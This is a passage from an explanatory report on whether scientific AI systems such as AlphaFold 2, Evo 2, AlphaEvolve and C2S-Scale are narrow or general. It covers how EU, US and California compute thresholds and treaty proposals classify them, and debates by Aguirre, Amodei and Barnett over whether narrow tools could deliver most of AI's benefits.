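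*Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) makes the strongest claim for general models. It compares a very large model trained on both general and scientific material with a specialised model trained on the same biological data. The general model scored 78.14 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, compared with 2.57 for the specialised model, and 72.70 on identifying what an enzyme does, compared with 19.79.

The gaps are very large, but the specialised model was apparently also a language model, tuned on the tasks that *Biology-Instructions* (2024) introduced, rather than a system designed around proteins like AlphaFold 2. Intern-S1-Pro was also larger, and its developers had rewritten the biological data in more fluent language. The result suggests that a stronger language model learns more from the same biological data, but not that it would beat the best specialised predictors.

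Larger general models might still outperform those predictors. *AI for Biologists* (2026) argues that growth alone will probably not be enough, because larger protein models have not consistently predicted the effects of mutations better than smaller ones. It describes new kinds of data, and model designs suited to them, as more promising. Future comparisons will also need new test questions. *LiveProteinBench* (2025) notes that the answers to older questions may already be in models' training data, since training data and tests often come from the same public databases.

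### Is a narrow tool still narrow inside a general agent?

AlphaFold 2 would remain narrow if Co-Scientist called it, because it would still only predict protein structures. The agent could be much more general than its tools, because it accepts a wider range of requests and decides how to use the tools' outputs. A tool and the whole agent can therefore be classified differently.

A system can also be narrower than one of its parts. BioReason includes Qwen3, which can discuss almost any subject, but Fallahpour and colleagues trained and tested the combined system on a few related questions about mutations. On that evidence, BioReason belongs at G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. C2S-Scale can only be classified as a whole because it has no separate biological model. It covers more kinds of task than STATE, including some in ordinary language, but nearly all of them concern cells.

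None of these classifications shows which part of a system produced a result. A fair test of an agent would have to compare it with the general model working without the specialised tools, and with biologists using those tools without the agent. If the biologists did as well as the agent, most of the result would be due to the tools, even though a general agent can use them too.

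## How do laws and treaty proposals draw the line?

Anyone who writes separate rules for general and narrow AI needs a test that companies and officials can apply. Most tests so far combine the amount of computing used to train a model with the kind of output it produces, the field its data come from, or a description of its breadth. These tests give different results for the disputed scientific systems, especially Evo 2.

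### The EU's definition of a general-purpose model

Article 3(63) of the EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before release. A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

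The Act contains no measure of significant generality. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission decided that it could not list the necessary abilities either, because such models vary too much. It proposed a rough criterion with two conditions:

- Training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.
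- The model can generate language, or can turn text into images or video. Language includes speech and computer code.

The Commission chose training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. For many language models, the estimate is

$$C \approx 6PD$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model trained on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 1 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

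The second condition is there because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission thinks no other kind of output allows such a wide range of tasks.

The criterion has exceptions in both directions. The European Commission gives the example of a model that only transcribes speech. It used $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold, and meets both conditions, but it is not general-purpose because its tasks are narrow. Other examples, which only play chess or simulate the weather, used as much compute but are also narrow and fail the second condition. Conversely, a model that misses the criterion still counts as general-purpose if it is exceptionally general.

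The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". For example, it calculated that a language model with 3.8 billion parameters fell below the threshold, at $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters exceeded it, at $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The Act sets a higher threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

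### What changed in 2026

The Commission's draft set the lower threshold at $10^{22}$ FLOP, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The Commission raised it tenfold in the final version because several models near the draft threshold came from universities and non-profit groups, and it did not consider them typical of what the Act should cover.

Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, still gives $10^{23}$ as the current figure. By then the EU had passed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI. There is more pressure to update the higher threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass a compute threshold dating from 2023, and that the Commission had not committed to the update that experts and EU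 governments wanted.

The criterion now has practical consequences. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). But the guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule" and says each case needs its own assessment.

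### The American rules

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was $10^{23}$, a thousand times lower, so a model could fall under the rule because it was specialised. The worry was that even a fairly small model of DNA or proteins might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

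California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of foundation models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents, among other duties. It has no separate threshold for biology. The law defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It would therefore exempt a very large model that only simulated the weather, as well as a broad but small language model.

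| Rule | Compute threshold | Other conditions | Main reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | $10^{23}$ | Generates language, or images or video from text | Breadth, with compute as a rough measure |
| EU, systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | Is a general-purpose model | Very advanced abilities |
| US order, general threshold | $10^{26}$ | None | Compute, as a sign of dangerous abilities |
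| US order, biological threshold | $10^{23}$ | Trained mainly on biological sequences | Field |
| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Broad data, general output, many tasks | Breadth and compute together |

The largest Evo 2 model used about $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP by the Commission's formula, which is 22 times the order's biological threshold but only about 2 per cent of California's. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 2.4 trillion bases, which puts it almost exactly at the biological threshold. The threshold never applied to either version, because the order ended a month before Evo 2's release. A threshold based on field is also imprecise. It counts training on fish DNA the same as training on the DNA of a dangerous virus, so leaving viruses that infect humans out of the training data, as Evo 2's developers did, would not have exempted the model.

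### The four systems under the EU test

These estimates use the Commission's formula and the developers' published figures. They are approximate, particularly for Evo 2 and AlphaProof, whose designs differ from the language models the formula was made for.

| System | Training compute | Generates language? | Probably a general-purpose model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (40 billion parameters) | About $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | Only if DNA counts | No, but arguable |
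| AlphaProof | Unclear, possibly above $10^{23}$ | Yes, as Lean code | No |
| AlphaEvolve | None of its own | Yes, through Gemini | Gemini is, but AlphaEvolve is not a model |
| C2S-Scale (27 billion parameters) | About $2.1 \times 10^{24}$, nearly all from Gemma | Yes | Its base model is |

**Evo 2** is far above the compute threshold, so its classification depends on its output. The guidelines do not mention DNA, and the closest of the Commission's examples is probably the weather model, which is not general-purpose. A lawyer could try to argue that DNA is text, since a genome is a string of letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. But the Commission included language because models can communicate and reason with it, and Evo 2 can do neither with DNA.

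But the Act also gives good grounds for treating Evo 2 as general. Under recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, models with at least a billion parameters that learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision (training without human labels) should count as general, and Evo 2 fits that description. The Commission could also use its exception for unusually general models, but it would then have to decide whether judging mutations, finding genes and writing genomes are distinct tasks, a problem that also affects the tests of generality.

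Even if Evo 2 were general-purpose, its developers might have few duties. The Act covers free models only if someone supplies them "in the course of a commercial activity". The Arc Institute is a non-profit, although its partner NVIDIA is not. Providers of open-source models are also exempt from most documentation rules unless their models pose systemic risk.

Training compute can be hard to work out, as it is for AlphaProof. One pass through its 300 billion tokens of pretraining data would take about $5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, so it would need about 19 passes to reach the threshold. Its main training loop then took 80,000 TPU days. Assuming each chip averaged $10^{14}$ operations a second, the loop would have used about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. But much of this went into searching for proofs, and for models without systemic risk, the European Commission counts only compute that contributes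 directly to changing the parameters. AlphaProof would pass the threshold during this loop if about a seventh of the loop's compute counted.

The compute Google spent on training Gemini would not count towards AlphaProof's total, even though Gemini wrote nearly all of AlphaProof's practice problems. The exact total probably matters little, because AlphaProof only proves or disproves statements in Lean and so should qualify for the same exception as the speech transcriber.

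AlphaEvolve has no trained network of its own, so the test for models applies only to the Gemini models inside it. Google has not published their training compute, but they are surely general-purpose. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act separates AI models from AI systems. The duties for general-purpose models still apply when a model is part of a system, so Google cannot avoid its duties for Gemini by selling it inside a specialised product.

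AlphaEvolve as a whole is harder to classify. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 100*, a system that contains a general-purpose model is itself a general-purpose system if the model allows it to serve a variety of purposes. Improving chip circuits and packing circles could count as separate purposes, or both could count as raising a program's score. The main duties apply to Gemini either way.

Nearly all of **C2S-Scale**'s training compute went into its base model, Gemma 2, which has 27 billion parameters and was trained on about 13 trillion tokens. Under a separate Commission rule, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which here would be about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Rizvi and colleagues describe a training corpus of more than a billion tokens of cell data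 and text. Training on even 100 billion tokens would reach only about 2 per cent of the compute threshold.

It is unclear whether that rule applies, because the team included people from both Yale and Google. If Google modified its own model, the Commission would treat C2S-Scale as a later stage of Gemma, so a model specialised in cells would legally be the same model as a general-purpose one.

### Rules that depend on use

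The AI Act also has rules for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, and these rules can apply to very narrow systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that the Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye specialist to operate on eyes.

A general system can also be high-risk under the Act. Mayer Brown reports that the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude those uses. This gives providers of general systems a reason to exclude them explicitly.

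Under the draft, officials would assess several connected AI systems as one if their joint output serves a high-risk purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. This would stop a company from escaping the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. Under the same law, one set of duties can therefore depend on a hybrid's general model and another on its combined purpose.

### Proposals to restrict general AI and permit narrow systems

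The laws described so far mostly require paperwork and safety measures. Some campaigners want to go further and ban the most powerful general systems while keeping narrow scientific tools available.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes rules that get stricter as a system has more of three properties: high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He is most worried about systems that combine all three, and their developers would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Systems that are clearly narrow, weak or passive would face lighter rules. Aguirre would also set hard limits of $10^{27}$ FLOP for training and $10^{20}$ operations a second for running a system.

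AlphaFold 2 would do well under these rules, since it is extremely good at one task and takes no actions. Evo 2 also has little autonomy, and its training compute is about 1/450 of the limit.

AlphaEvolve is harder to classify. It has a kind of autonomy, since it works through thousands of rounds without human help, and it produces expert-level results. It would have two of the three properties if officials judged its generality by what users can ask it to do, but if they judged it by Gemini's abilities, it would have all three and face the strictest liability. Google could argue that AlphaEvolve's autonomy is limited because it can only edit a program and wait for a score, but that argument would not apply to Gemini, which Google also sells for many other uses.

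The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a stricter proposal in November 2025. MIRI is a research group that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under its draft international agreement, states would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, monitor those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and limit further training of an existing model to $10^{23}$ FLOP. The agreement's governing body could make exceptions for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe.

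The draft's compute limit applies to both narrow and general models. The largest Evo 2 model used more than twice the limit, so its developers would have needed an exception. The 7-billion-parameter version would only have needed monitoring. AlphaProof's main training loop might have broken the limit on further training, depending on how officials counted its search. Officials would also have had to decide whether mathematics is a safe field.

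C2S-Scale's training on cell data was probably small enough to be allowed, but its base model, Gemma 2, took about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and would have needed an exception. An exception for medical technology might cover a narrow drug-discovery model, but it could also cover a new general model whose developer promised to use it in medicine. Officials would therefore have to check the base model as well as the intended field.

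AlphaEvolve could keep running on existing Gemini models if states left those in use, but it would miss the improvements that come with larger new ones. The draft also restricts research that would make AI training more efficient, which AlphaEvolve has done by speeding up Gemini's own training. This rule depends on a task's purpose, however narrow the system is, so using AlphaEvolve could break the agreement on one task and comply with it on the next.

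### Can imprecise categories be good enough?

A defender of these rules could reply that law rarely has exact categories. Drivers don't become dangerous at exactly the speed limit, and people don't become mature on their eighteenth birthday, but both lines are useful because they are easy to apply. Where a number works badly, legislators can list the things they want to control, as they do with illegal drugs, or let a regulator decide individual cases.

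The EU uses all of these methods. The compute threshold is an easy way to sort most models, the list of outputs excludes most scientific simulators, and the Commission can deal with exceptions and change the criterion as it learns more. It consulted experts before publishing the guidelines, and JRC (2025) lists the six resulting reports, including one on how to categorise general-purpose models. The Commission may later use benchmarks, which would measure what models can do more directly than compute does.

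The method works reasonably well for the four systems here, even without a perfect definition of generality. Only Evo 2 is a close case under the EU's model test, and misclassifying it would probably either make its developers prepare some unnecessary documents or leave regulators without documents they should have.

Classification mistakes would matter more under a ban. If officials wrongly classed Evo 2 as a forbidden model, biologists could lose a useful tool. If they wrongly exempted a powerful general model because its developer called it a medical system, the ban could fail at its main purpose. Lawmakers or treaty negotiators would have to decide which mistake is worse and set the limits accordingly. MIRI's proposal sets a low compute limit, which would miss fewer dangerous models but catch some harmless scientific ones, and it includes exceptions to let the harmless ones through.

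Hybrids would remain difficult even if regulators had more discretion, because two careful regulators could still disagree about whether to assess AlphaEvolve or the Gemini model it uses. Legislators can settle that in advance by requiring both assessments. A treaty could limit the training of general models and separately permit scientific products that use an approved one. AlphaEvolve could then remain legal as a narrow product, but its developers would still need permission to train a more powerful Gemini for it.

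## Do these systems show whether great benefits need general AI?

How much people would lose from a ban on the most powerful general systems depends on whether scientific tools could bring most of the benefits they expect from AI. Opponents of general AI cite AlphaFold as an example of what narrow tools can do, while supporters cite it as an early sign of something much larger.

### Tools for human experts

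Aguirre wants people to develop powerful tools instead of AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than humans. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that this would sacrifice surprisingly little. He says people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model from 2023, could drive 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth even if nobody trained a bigger one. Aguirre adds that some of the most capable systems are narrow and need little computing. By his figure, AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth as much as GPT-4.

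Aguirre's main point is that these fields already have scientists to do the work. Nuclear physics has nuclear physicists, and medicine has biologists and chemists who want better tools and would use them well. He accepts that cures would come later this way and calls the delay "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because people might lose everything if they rush, and they can still build general AI once they know how to make it safe.

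But some of Aguirre's tools are general. He would allow general systems that only answer questions, general systems that are no better than people, and combinations of AI and ordinary software that people can monitor. He also expects some developers to spend perhaps half of a model's training budget on broad pretraining and the rest on a narrower set of skills. AlphaProof Nexus and C2S-Scale would fit among these tools. His case therefore supports the conclusion that great benefits do not need AI that is general, autonomous and superhuman all at once, which is a weaker claim than the sufficiency argument makes.

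*We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, is closer to the sufficiency argument. It points out that nearly all technology so far has been specialised, including cars and aeroplanes, yet a world full of such machines would look magical to someone from the 17th century. It argues that specialised AI would have a similar effect, and that AlphaFold is far more valuable to humanity than language models. It acknowledges that a superintelligence with the right goals could do more than any collection of narrow systems, and that the collection might cost more to build.

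The essay's title claims only that narrow AI is enough for an amazing future, but the text makes the stronger claim that narrow systems working with people could achieve almost anything. The title's claim is much easier to defend, since good treatments for a few major diseases would be a large step towards such a future. But anyone deciding whether to give up general AI also needs to know how much more benefit it would bring, and the essay's concession about superintelligence leaves that open.

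### Are specialists better value?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that specialists outperform generalists given the same resources, and they draw support from both computing and ecology. An organism that can live in many environments has some traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any one of them. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the "bitter lesson" that methods which make good use of more computing tend to beat methods built on expert knowledge. Developers may therefore need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but they would still gain by training it on proteins alone. For science and medicine, the paper recommends building the strongest possible specialists and designing how these systems work together.

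*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum essay, predicts that 1,000 different narrow networks would outperform a single general one at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing. A commenter objects that a general system may be cheaper and more robust because it can carry knowledge from one task to another.

Which side is right depends partly on how many tasks share the cost of the general model. Suppose a general model costs 1,000 units to pretrain and 1 more unit to adapt to each task, while a specialist costs 20 units. For $n$ tasks, the totals are

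$$\text{general: } 1000 + n \qquad \text{specialists: } 20n$$

In an invented example where both approaches work equally well, ten tasks cost 1,010 units with a general model and 200 with specialist models. A hundred tasks cost 1,100 units with the general model and 2,000 with specialists, and the general model is cheaper from 53 tasks onwards. In practice, the two approaches often don't work equally well. Evo 2 covers many species with one network, for example, but GPN-Star did better at predicting the effects of mutations.

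Companies also build general models for reasons unrelated to science, such as writing software and answering customers. A laboratory that adapts one of these models pays only for the adaptation. The efficiency argument would therefore be strong if developers had to build every AI system from nothing, but it is much weaker when general models already exist. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data before they specialise, so even their case for specialists allows for broad initial training.

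### Mathematics as a step towards general AI

Google DeepMind opened the announcement of its 2024 Olympiad result with the promise of general AI and ended it with the hope that systems like Gemini would get better at mathematics and "broader reasoning". It also mentioned an experimental system, built on Gemini, that worked in ordinary language and showed promise on the same problems. General language models reached gold-medal scores a year later, so the more general approach overtook the specialised one.

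AlphaGeometry 2, one of the two systems the company used together in 2024, fits this account less well. It combines a language model with a program that works out the consequences of geometric facts by fixed rules. The developers based the language model on Gemini but trained it from scratch on artificially generated data, so it apparently has a general model's design without its general knowledge. The system could solve 83 per cent of the Olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, compared with 53 per cent for its predecessor, and it solved the 2024 problem 19 seconds after receiving a formal statement of it. Knowledge of unrelated subjects would presumably not have improved these results.

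Critics of the extrapolation argument can also point out that general models have caught up with specialised ones mostly in mathematics and programming, where automatic checking is quick. In biology, the best predictors of protein structure and of many mutation effects are still specialised.

Supporters can fairly reply that the 2024 announcement itself said AI systems still struggled with general mathematical problems, and that anyone who had treated this as a lasting limit would soon have been wrong. The mathematical results are a reason not to rule out general models overtaking specialized systems in biology too. But rapid progress in mathematics, where feedback is instant, is poor evidence of how fast a model would improve at work in which each answer takes weeks of growing cells.

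### Amodei's virtual biologist

Dario Amodei gives the most detailed version of the extrapolation argument in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and once worked as a biologist. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works on its own for days or weeks, controls laboratory equipment and runs as millions of copies. He expects it to achieve in five to ten years the progress in biology that would otherwise take 50 to 100.

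Many biologists doubt that AI can do so much, because they think it can analyse their data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells robots or people to run them, and invents new methods of measurement, rather than just a tool for analysing data.

Some arithmetic shows why he insists on the whole job. Suppose that the stages of a research project follow one another, and that AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

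$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If data analysis takes a fifth of a project's time and a tool makes it instant, the project is only 1.25 times as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the work 100 times as fast, the project is about 9 times as fast. The remaining tenth, perhaps spent waiting for animals to age, limits the speedup to 10 times, however fast the AI is.

A narrow tool can still affect a large share of the work. AlphaFold's predictions can replace some experiments that take months, as well as speed up the analysis of existing data. The AI Amodei describes would also be held up by the slow stages. He lists the speed of the physical world, missing data and the complexity of living things among the limits on what intelligence can do, and suggests working around them by running many projects in parallel.

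That plan works only if a shortage of talent limits the number of discoveries, and Amodei gives several reasons to think it does. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. The same few people often make these discoveries, frequently in small projects that looked unpromising. Some could have come much earlier. Amodei says biologists had known of CRISPR, which is part of the immune system of bacteria, for 25 years before anyone saw that it could edit genes.

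This evidence is about human scientists, and other explanations fit it too. For example, a researcher who makes one discovery attracts money, students and equipment that help with the next. The CRISPR example is also weaker than it sounds, because biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s but did not work out that they belonged to an immune system until the 2000s. For most of those 25 years, they could not have thought of using that system as a tool. Cleverer researchers might have understood the sequences sooner, but they might still have needed the many bacterial genomes that laboratories sequenced in the meantime.

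Amodei's evidence from AI is AlphaFold and AlphaProteo, a related system for designing proteins. He calls their success a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". It shows that AI can beat decades of careful physical modelling at one stage of research. Most of the gain he predicts depends on AI also being able to choose the problem, design the experiment and notice when the method is wrong, which these two systems don't demonstrate.

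Amodei also expects general AI to design better specialised tools, including successors to AlphaFold. AlphaEvolve already does this on a small scale, using Gemini to write narrow programs that search for matrix multiplication methods or schedule computing jobs. If he is right, many benefits could come from narrow tools but still depend on general AI to create those tools.

### How capable does the language model have to be?

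AlphaEvolve is a problem for anyone who wants to stop at narrow AI, because it depends on Gemini, a general-purpose model. Defenders of narrow AI can answer that Gemini only proposes edits inside a fixed loop, so a much more limited model might be enough, as FunSearch's code-only model was for short functions.

This answer is better as a point about safety than as a defence of the sufficiency argument. A general model may well be easier to control if it is confined to one step of a loop, but somebody still has to build it. This is therefore a bigger problem for *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, which calls for development to move away from general models, than for Aguirre, who would keep many of them.

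Aguirre's proposal has a different drawback. He would stop well short of superhuman general AI, so models of roughly today's strength would have to be good enough. They may be for many purposes, but general models released only a few months after the one in AlphaProof Nexus resolved two to three times as many of the 492 sequence conjectures. If that pattern continued, limiting new models would mean giving up some results. How much this matters depends on whether the lost results would be minor conjectures or major treatments.

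### Who chooses the problems?

The forum essay *Is There a Sound Argument for Generality in AI?* proposes a "subtraction test". The test is to imagine that separate narrow models together provide every ability expected from general AI, and then to consider what is still missing. If nothing is missing, people want a long list of abilities and don't need generality itself.

The missing part may be the ability to handle problems that nobody listed in advance. The essay compares a system with 1,000 fixed abilities to one with 100 abilities that extend to slightly unfamiliar tasks. The smaller set could be worth more if the system can keep extending it, by solving a neighbouring problem and then using what it learned to solve one further away. If it can't, the 1,000 fixed abilities may be better.

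People can do some of this extending themselves. They chose the question about interferon that led C2S-Scale to silmitasertib, and stating a mathematical problem better for AlphaEvolve sometimes helped far more than improving the search. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* counts this reliance on people as an advantage. If narrow AI works only when people give it a problem and apply the result, controlling it mostly means controlling those people.

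Human choices contributed a lot in these examples, but it's unclear whether people chose the best problems, because nobody gave an AI the same freedom and compared the results. Amodei is concerned with the connections that people miss, which can't be found by looking only at the problems people chose. Co-Scientist comes closest to a test because it picks its own narrower questions within a goal set by a researcher, but no published comparison isolates the effect of its choice of questions.

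People also have limited time. If tools made every other stage of research 100 times as fast, but a biologist still needed a month to think of a good question, that month would become the slowest part of the project. Better tools might therefore gradually strengthen the case for automating the choice of problems, even if people choose them well now. Aguirre would respond that millions of experts could work in parallel, just as Amodei points to millions of copies of an AI.

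### Would better medical AI be enough without a larger economy?

Matthew Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general agents that can replace workers in many kinds of job. He wrote this in March 2026, in reply to a comment on his January post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. The commenter, Guy Raveh, had written that most of AI's advances in science seemed to have come from AI systems for biology like AlphaFold, so society could speed those up and slow language models down.

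Barnett's reason is that a medical discovery is useless until somebody can make and deliver it. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners need liquid helium and research alone would not have created the plants to produce it on a large scale. He therefore predicts that better medical AI by itself would not cure cancer, reverse ageing or prevent Alzheimer's disease.

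Mechanize's *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* develops the same idea. It argues that AI that does medical research is "necessary but insufficient", and that AI workers would also have to build and run the industries that new treatments rely on. Barnett has a commercial interest in this conclusion, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but not to dismiss it. He founded Mechanize with Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, and their launch announcement, which Zvi quotes in *You Better Mechanize*, describes a company that makes training environments and data for "the full automation of the economy".

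Barnett and Erdil had already made a broader economic case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which criticises Amodei and Demis Hassabis for expecting so much from research. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, which summarises and critiques the essay, part of their evidence is that research and development has contributed only about 20 per cent of past productivity growth. But productivity is a poor measure of medical benefit. A drug that gives retired people ten more healthy years could be one of the greatest achievements in history and yet add little to output per worker.

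The argument about delivery is a reason to expect less from both narrow tools and virtual biologists. Even a perfectly designed scanner needs the same helium whether a narrow program, a general AI or a person designed it. How much less we should expect depends on the treatment. A new pill may need only the factories, pharmacies and doctors that already exist, while another treatment might require new machines in every hospital. Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of getting successful drugs into use. He also thinks that very effective treatments pass through trials faster, and cites the COVID vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months.

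To turn this into an argument for general AI, Barnett must also assume that general agents would build the missing industries much sooner than people with narrow tools would. This is plausible for design, planning and administration. But a digital agent can't pour concrete or weld a pipe, so it would have to direct people or robots, and specialised machines could do some of the physical work. *We don't need AGI for an amazing future* includes automated production and self-driving vehicles in its hopes for narrow AI. None of the scientific systems in this debate has built or run an industry, so they provide no evidence on whether general agents would do it sooner.

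Barnett and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* points out that much of a researcher's job takes more than reasoning, including the ability to act, handle images and other material, and keep track of a long project. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too. If so, Amodei's virtual biologist and Barnett's general workers would become possible at about the same time. The general workers could then help expand the economy, so the virtual biologist's discoveries would not have to wait for people to expand it alone.

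Barnett also thinks that usefulness and danger can't be separated, because general agents are risky for the same reason they would speed up technology. Aguirre partly agrees, admitting that a very capable general system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to another Mechanize essay that the path of technology is not fixed and society can develop some technologies ahead of others. Drago may be right about what society can choose, but this leaves open how much it would lose by choosing tools.

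That loss affects how long a delay would be worth accepting. Barnett says that delaying AI by a decade would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. This figure looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or roughly 600 million in a decade. Barnett also assumes that the medical progress would wait for general AI. If narrow tools could save half of those people in the meantime, the delay would lead to half as many deaths. Barnett would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay for a single point. Between those extremes, the answer could depend on how much good the narrow tools do.

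### Use, necessity and improvement

Much of the disagreement comes from treating these statements as if they were the same:

- **Use:** a general model helped to produce the result.
- **Necessity:** the result would not have come about without a general model.
- **Improvement:** a more general or more autonomous model would have done better.

Using a general model to get a result doesn't show that the result required one. Someone may have chosen it for convenience when a narrow model would have worked. Even if the result did require a general model, a more general one might not have improved it.

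| System | Did it use a general model? | Was a general model necessary? | Would a more general one have done better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No | Untested |
| AlphaProof | Yes, for practice problems and candidate answers | Unknown, as a translator trained only on mathematics might have been enough | General models later scored higher at the Olympiad, but they were also newer |
| AlphaProof Nexus | Yes, to write the proofs | A strong language model was, but perhaps not a general one | Newer models did better on similar problems, perhaps through skill alone |
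| AlphaEvolve | Yes, to propose programs | Not for some results, and unknown for the rest | Stronger models did better, but nobody varied breadth by itself |
| Evo 2 | No | No | More kinds of DNA widened its range but did not help on every task |
| STATE | No | No | Untested |
| C2S-Scale | Yes, as its starting point | Unknown | Larger versions did better, perhaps through size alone |

The developers describe how they built each system in the table, so we know whether it used a general model. It is harder to establish whether the result required one. A single success without a general model is enough to show that none was needed, as with AlphaFold 2. The chip circuit that AlphaEvolve simplified didn't require one either, since Google's other design software found the same change. To show that a general model was necessary, one would have to rule out every other way of reaching the result.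 An ablation can't do this, because it shows only that a particular system fails without one of its parts, and a team that had never had that part might have built a different system.

The sufficiency argument also holds only if the remaining benefits can be achieved without general models. AlphaFold 2 succeeded on a problem that had a well-defined question, a public archive of solved structures and a clear measure of accuracy. Narrow tools may be able to solve other problems with those features, but nobody knows how many of the great benefits depend on such problems. Alzheimer's disease may not be such a problem. Amodei thinks that biologists still lack the measurement tools to find out what causes it, so a network built to predict the cause would have little data to learn from.

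The extrapolation argument depends most on the claim that results improve as systems become more general, and the evidence for that claim is the weakest. Newer base models have brought better results in mathematics and programming, but they are usually larger and more skilled as well as more general. Isolating the effect of generality would require comparing two models of equal size, one of them trained only on mathematics and code, and the studies of Nexus and AlphaEvolve did not include this comparison.

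Testing the effect of autonomy would need a different experiment. One group of laboratories could let an AI agent choose their projects while a similar group chose its own, with the same tools, staff and budget. After several years, independent biologists could count how many of each group's new methods other laboratories had adopted. This comparison would be much better evidence about Amodei's forecast than another Olympiad medal.

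## Does an unclear boundary defeat either argument?

The sufficiency argument and the extrapolation argument both depend on classifying certain systems as narrow or general, and several of the best-known scientific systems are hard to classify. But a distinction can still be useful when its boundary is unclear. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* points out that nobody can name the minute at which day becomes night, yet 2 p.m. is day and 2 a.m. is night. The politician Edmund Burke made the same comparison in 1770, in a passage that Claremont McKenna College reproduces, and concluded that "light and darkness are upon the whole tolerably distinguishable". Similarly, AlphaFold 2 is narrow and Gemini is general, even though AlphaEvolve is hard to classify.

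### Heaps, tall men and general systems

Philosophers call a word vague if it has borderline cases, which people who understand the word judge differently. *Vagueness*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of whether a man 180 cm tall counts as tall. It models the uncertainty with a cut-off that varies around 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. In this model, a man of 180 cm has a 50 per cent chance of counting as tall, a man of 185 cm has an 84 per cent chance, and a man of 195 cm almost certainly counts.

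The best-known puzzle about vague words is the sorites paradox. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It follows, absurdly, that a million grains don't make a heap. One could similarly argue that a system with one task is narrow and that adding one task never makes a narrow system general, so even Gemini is narrow. Starting from Gemini and removing one task at a time, one could also argue that AlphaFold 2 is general.

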